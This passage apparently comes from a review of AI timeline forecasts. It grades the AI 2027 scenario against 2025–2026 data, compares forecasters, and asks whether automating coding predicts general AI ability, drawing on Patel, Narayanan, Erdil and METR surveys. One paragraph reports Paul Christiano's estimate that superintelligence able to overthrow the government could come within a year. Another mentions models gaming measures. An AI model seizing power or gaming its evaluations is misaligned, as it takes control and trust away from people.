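The group has also used *AI 2027* as a forecasting tool by measuring how fast events are moving compared with its scenario. For each numerical prediction, the group estimates a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had AI companies reaching valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so valuation moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

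*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. Grouping the predictions into categories, so that a subject with many predictions wouldn't dominate, gave between 58% and 66%, depending on how the categories were combined. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse indicator.

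The results varied a lot:

- **SWE-bench Verified** was well behind. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- **Research uplift** was behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025.
- **Training runs** may have been behind. The authors thought nobody had done one substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, but were very unsure.
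- **Revenue** was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.
- **Time horizon** was on schedule compared with a typical run of the original model (a pace of 1.04), but behind the faster curve that the group had mistakenly published (0.66).

By August the overall pace was 70–90%, depending on which measures the authors chose and how they combined them. Some of this improvement may come from dropping the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, since SWE-bench had been one of the worst results in February. Research uplift was still far behind the other measures. The authors' biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, which showed no increase in the survey they used.

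The story's events also vary in accuracy. The authors thought the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. In the mid-2026 chapter, China merges its AI projects under government direction, which doesn't seem to have happened. The predicted gap between the best American and Chinese models was about six months, close to the seven months the authors measured.

To turn a pace into a date, the authors divide the time a milestone takes in the story by the pace. Coding automation comes 21 months after April 2025 in *AI 2027*:

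months from April 2025 = 21 / pace

At 75% this gives 28 months, or August 2027. It gives March 2027 at 90%, October 2027 at 70%, and March 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo used the 75% result to make his August forecast one month earlier.

The November estimate is hard to reconcile with these grades. If AI's speedup of progress was five months ahead of schedule, it had covered 24 months of the story in 19 months, a pace of about 1.26. Yet in August the closely related measure of research uplift had been the furthest behind. AI's contribution probably grew, but much of the change must come from using METR's evidence instead of the authors' own rough estimates. The grades for revenue and benchmarks are therefore much more trustworthy than the grade for research uplift, which matters most to the story.

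Naam gives *AI 2027* a far worse grade. He calculates that the time horizons it forecast at 80% success were 111 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google. The problems with comparing METR's horizons to employees' tasks apply here too, but they are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap. *AI 2027* has predicted test scores much better than it has predicted how long AI can work unaided inside a company.

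### How other forecasters did

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with predictions by several groups and by himself. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Leaders of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

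| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
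| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd blames his errors partly on being unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI progress stayed on the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. The same amount of progress that takes a model from 2% to 4% takes it from 10% to 20%, not 12%.

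He considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The results support that, but when progress is faster than almost everyone expected, the most aggressive forecasters will look best whether or not their reasoning was good, and most of them would have looked worst if AI had slowed down in 2025. Forecasters did better over shorter periods. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, but according to Lifland and Kokotajlo they were seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified.

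### Do dates that keep moving mean anything?

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for TED-AI about two and a half years later, then moved it about a year and a half earlier by April 2026. Anyone planning around these dates would have had to change their plans twice in a year. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* asked whether the estimates could swing widely with little warning, and the November update suggests that they can.

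Revisions of this size count less against the forecasts than they may seem to, because the forecasters never claimed much precision. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and a two-year shift in the median doesn't contradict a forecast that wide. From November 2020 until at least April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. Those dates distinguish his view from that of someone who expects AGI in 2050, but they aren't precise enough for anyone to decide whether to prepare for 2028 or 2030.

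The AI Futures Project's main defence is that an explicit model lets readers see which assumptions changed. When a reader of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said that the reasons for an update would be more interesting than the new dates, Lifland agreed and pointed to the group's explanations. These explanations are useful because someone who disagrees with how the December model treats experiment compute, for instance, can remove about a year of the delay and keep the rest.

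Mistakes are also easier to find in an explicit model than in a forecast based on intuition. In a later review of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, Scott Alexander found that they had predicted spending and the price of computing power quite well, but had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over ten years, the assumed rate gives a 14-fold improvement and the real one gives about 59,000-fold. Cotra had taken the lower figure mainly from a single paper about an old image-recognition task.

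In December 2025, Kokotajlo had also said that continued fast progress on benchmarks, or revenue growing at least fourfold in 2026, would make his dates earlier, and that revenue only doubling would make them later. By April, benchmarks were still rising fast and Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year, so he moved his dates earlier. An informative forecast should change with the evidence in this way. But he had also written that he expected private information to bring his dates forward within a few months. A forecaster who expects to revise his dates in a particular direction should generally do so right away, so Mowshowitz's complaint about overdue updates is partly justified.

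The defence is weakest for November. The model could explain December's five-year shift almost year by year, but the forecasters couldn't determine why it had given such a low probability to METR's result three months later, and they changed their forecasts before repairing it.

The predictions scored so far cover benchmarks, revenue and other trends over a year or two. These scores don't test the predicted date of an automated coder, because AI hasn't reached that milestone, or the assumption that the trends lead there. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would be a much harder test, and that date is close. But the forecast applies only if nobody substantially slows AI development, so nobody will be able to score it if companies pause, as the same post urges them to do.

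## Whether a coding milestone tells us when general ability arrives

AI could take over AI research in 2027 and still be unable to do an ordinary office job. Anyone who uses a coding milestone to predict general ability is relying on a chain of events:

1. AI does all the coding at a leading AI company.
2. AI learns to do the rest of AI research.
3. These automated researchers build AI that can master the skills earlier systems lacked.
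4. AI matches human experts at nearly all mental work.

In Mowshowitz's summary of the later steps, a company with a superhuman AI researcher can use it to build better AI, so the company soon has AI that could automate all white-collar work.

Anthropic officially forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt worked out how fast AI would have to progress for that to happen. In his timeline, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, AI automates research engineering in December 2026 and all AI research in February 2027, then reaches Anthropic's standard in March. Other fields lag behind AI research at first in this timeline, then catch up because AI needs less and less data to learn each one and helps collect it. Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast a 6% chance, mainly because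 the trends pointed to a later date for automated engineering, and he doubted the dates more than the order of the steps.

Each extra step makes the whole chain less likely. If a forecaster thinks each of the three later steps has a 70% chance of happening within a year of the one before, and the steps are independent, the chance that all three do is about 34%. The steps probably aren't independent, because AI that can run a research project already has some of the skills other jobs need, so the true figure would be higher.

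### From coding to AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of research by itself, and eventually runs whole projects. One company researcher thought a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at AI research.

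The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for this step by comparing AI research with mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he recounts that AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians prove conjectures partly to understand mathematics better, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a method works. Persistently trying combinations of known ideas could therefore be more useful to the company than to a mathematician.

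Patel's example is the transformer. Researchers already knew about attention, its main ingredient, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks they could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

The usual objection is that ideas are harder to automate than their execution. Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished the two, and many of them expected ideas to be harder. Two said the difficulty was in validation, because AI can easily produce many ideas but someone has to pick out the good ones.

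Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a related objection in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He argues that developers can't train creativity as they train coding because it is "the epitome of an unverifiable task". A company might claim to have self-improving AI when it only has a program that tries many small changes and keeps the ones that work.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also expects engineering to advance quickly. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that models will be superhuman at running large systems of AI chips within a few years. That would make experiments far easier, but he doesn't think it would make the models themselves very different in nature.

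Claude Opus 5.5's success against human experts in TasteVal is evidence against the strongest version of this objection, but only for research with quick feedback. Coding automation therefore seems to predict automated research well if AI can keep improving through trial and measurement, but less well if further progress requires a new kind of model.

Forecasters can also easily start counting too early. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades but a 90% horizon of more like hours or days. Such an AI could rebuild an enormous program and still need engineers to supervise its everyday work.

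### From AI research to other skills

If AI takes over AI research, it will still have to get good at law, sales and management, which AI researchers know very little about.

The best reason to expect general ability to follow a coding milestone is that learning methods tend to be general. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. GPT-6 is still a narrow system in his view, but it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did.

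This argument also depends on training data, because a better method is of little use without material to learn from. Patel helped run a study that compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic data, which automated AI researchers could work on without help from lawyers or doctors. But the study covered only pretraining, and skills such as negotiation may depend more on later training.

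One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work of building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel suggested measuring how well a model predicts unseen text, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether it could work out general relativity from texts written before 1700. These would be useful tests of learning ability, but none shows whether an AI would make a good insurance adjuster. A company's models could therefore improve on all of them without the company knowing how far they were from general ability.

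Chan, Winter and colleagues note that faster AI research may also help less in fields such as biology, where progress may depend on slow feedback from the physical world. The latest International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes AI's skills as uneven in February. Leading systems answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long tasks.

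Some people think AI could be decisive without closing these gaps. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He thinks people would have very little chance of competing even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. If he is right, it is wrong to focus our worry on how soon AI can do every office job.

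### Learning on the job

Patel himself used to be one of the better-known sceptics. In June 2025 he called learning "a huge bottleneck", because models don't improve with practice at a job as people do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were training models on one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that there would be little point in this if a system that learns like a person were close.

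In November 2026 Patel said he expected superintelligence by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. His view of what current models lack is the same, and he still says that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor", but he now expects automated researchers to fix the problem.

How much a coding milestone tells us about when general ability will arrive depends on whether an automated coder can also learn on the job. If a company put one to work in its purchasing department, it might read every manual by the end of the first morning and still be making its first-week mistakes six months later. A new human buyer would also make mistakes for a few months, but would learn which suppliers deliver late and which managers like to be consulted, and would gradually stop needing help.

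Whether general ability is close depends on why the AI isn't learning. It may have a poor method of learning from experience. If so, automated researchers could look for a better one inside a data centre, testing each candidate on unfamiliar software or games within hours. The coding milestone would then be a useful early sign of general ability.

Alternatively, the AI may lack information that exists only in purchasing departments. It takes months to find out whether a supplier is reliable, and a million automated researchers wouldn't make the deliveries arrive sooner. The company could place copies of the AI with many customers and pool what the copies learn, if the customers agree. It might still have to do this for one occupation after another, in which case general ability could come years after automated coding.

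A poor learning method seems the more likely problem. People learn this job from a few months of experience, so it can't require very much new information. But people also bring decades of dealing with other people, which may be what the AI is missing.

Whether a coding milestone tells us when general ability arrives also depends on how general ability is defined. The AI Futures Project's standard for top-expert-dominating AI allows three months of preparation, so an AI that never learned anything while working could meet it if its developers could train it for each job in advance.

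### Broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy rather than research. They think research takes so many different skills that AI will already be doing many other jobs by the time it can do all of research.

If AI made people 10% more productive in jobs that account for half the economy, output would rise by about 5%. This could happen while AI companies still needed their engineers for the hardest coding, so a forecaster watching for an automated coder would have nothing to report. Yet the effect on the economy would already be several times the direct effect of automating coding. Patel puts all of information technology at about 1% of the economy, so automating all of it would directly save roughly 1%.

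This case shows that a coding milestone can be a poor guide to economic effects. It doesn't show that general ability could arrive before the milestone, because AI that helps a little with everything is far from matching experts at everything. For general ability to arrive first, AI would have to master most other professions while still failing at some programming, which is one of the things it does best.

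Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, expects AI sooner than he apparently used to. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists an earlier podcast interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu under the title "AGI is still 30 years away". In November 2026, Erdil told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that there was a 10–20% chance that software alone would drive an explosion in AI progress within three years. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

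Daniel Kokotajlo, who took part in the same discussion, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. He expects AI's weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, to "melt away" soon after it takes over AI research. Erdil doubts that AI could get so much more out of a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. They disagree more about what happens after AI automates research than about whether AI is good at coding.

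Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, by next year. Patel treats fast learning of new games as a sign of general ability, but Erdil evidently doesn't think beating games means full automation is near. Success at games alone therefore wouldn't settle their disagreement.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the pace of change depends mostly on how organisations take up AI. In their framework, *AI as Normal Technology*, AI is as transformative as the Industrial Revolution but spreads over decades. Narayanan treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate goals, and says reaching one doesn't imply reaching another.

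His evidence comes from software engineering. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging it, and delivering something the engineer can be accountable for. AI has sped up the writing and debugging, which was originally perhaps a third of the work. By Amdahl's law, making that third instant would make engineers only 1.5 times as productive. Reliability is another obstacle. His team found that AI agents' reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy rose dramatically.

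In September 2026, Narayanan argued in response to Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads that delegating tasks to AI is a long way from automating a whole process, and further still from faster progress or an intelligence explosion. Many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code but still need people. He predicts that automating every task in most office jobs wouldn't cause a sudden change either, because people would still do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify.

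Software teams are a weaker precedent than they look, because a team that still needs its engineers doesn't, by definition, have an automated coder, however much code the AI writes. Narayanan in effect predicts that AI could do every task anyone can specify and still not reach the milestone. He also wrote before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which suggests that delegation has sped up progress in at least one company.

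The argument is stronger when it concerns effects on the world. Narayanan points out that developing a medical treatment can take 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, which a laboratory can't avoid by building a better model. Sarma and colleagues separate forecasts into three stages: what AI can do, whether organisations use it, and how society changes as a result. Clinical trials delay the last two stages but don't prevent AI from becoming as good at designing drugs as the best chemists.

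Narayanan says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, though he doesn't expect even that to put everyone out of work. He also thinks existing AI could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if the models don't improve further. So his economic forecast depends very little on when AI automates coding.

### What each forecaster would predict

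Forecasters who rely on coding milestones expect automated coding to lead to general ability. Others, such as Erdil and Barnett, expect AI's skills to spread across many kinds of work at the same time. The two groups' predictions differ most for the period just before and after AI automates coding.

| | Milestone forecaster | General-ability forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Speeds up sharply after AI automates coding, and needs no human researchers within months or a few years | Speeds up moderately, and needs people until AI can do most other skilled work |
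| Jobs | Change first for programmers and AI researchers, then for nearly everyone in a short time | Change gradually in many occupations, some of them before programming |
| Economy | Shows little of what is coming until late | Grows faster as AI spreads, well before AI automates research |

So far, the evidence from AI research somewhat favors the milestone forecaster, given METR's estimate. The evidence from jobs is less informative. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at companies that blamed layoffs of software engineers on AI and found that every one was under financial pressure. But a milestone forecaster would also expect companies to keep their engineers until AI can do all the coding.

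Economic effects could also be a misleading sign of when general ability arrives. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while a fifth expected a public release. Some thought computing power might be worth more to a company's own research than to its customers, but others thought companies would need the revenue from a release. If companies do keep these models to themselves, an AI could have broad abilities for some time before outsiders saw any effect on jobs or growth.

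Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that should make people with long timelines reconsider. One is AI completing several-week software projects by itself, which METR has already seen for projects that are easy to check. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimated the share Claude leads at 26% in August.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

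The people Field and colleagues interviewed mostly agreed on the path to automated research but disagreed about what would happen after that. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the 25 interviews included technical doubts that progress would become explosive. Eleven people mentioned limits on computing power, and five mentioned limits on data.

Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have watched the technology improve up close, and some said earlier objections had turned out to be wrong. But they also chose to work at these companies, which have reasons to exaggerate. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the study can't show which group is right or how common either view is. It also predates most of the progress of 2026. *When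 AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reported a similar division in January between people who expected fully automated research and people who saw AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. This meant that effective compute would have to grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

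| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters more than doubled their estimate when told to assume that AI could do the month-long projects, which suggests that much of their doubt was about whether AI would get that far. The experts hardly changed theirs. But they thought acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, so they apparently saw a large difference between completing a research project and replacing a researcher. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical than the experts even under that assumption.

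Neither group thought it likely that AI outperforming people at month-long projects would triple the pace of progress by 2029. This counts against expecting general ability to follow quickly from a coding milestone, which is even easier to reach. But there were only 18 participants, and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. They also answered more than a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and would probably give higher figures now.

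The groups disagreed far more about the world outside AI companies. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and global energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The groups still disagreed when they assumed that AI progress became three or ten times as fast. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.
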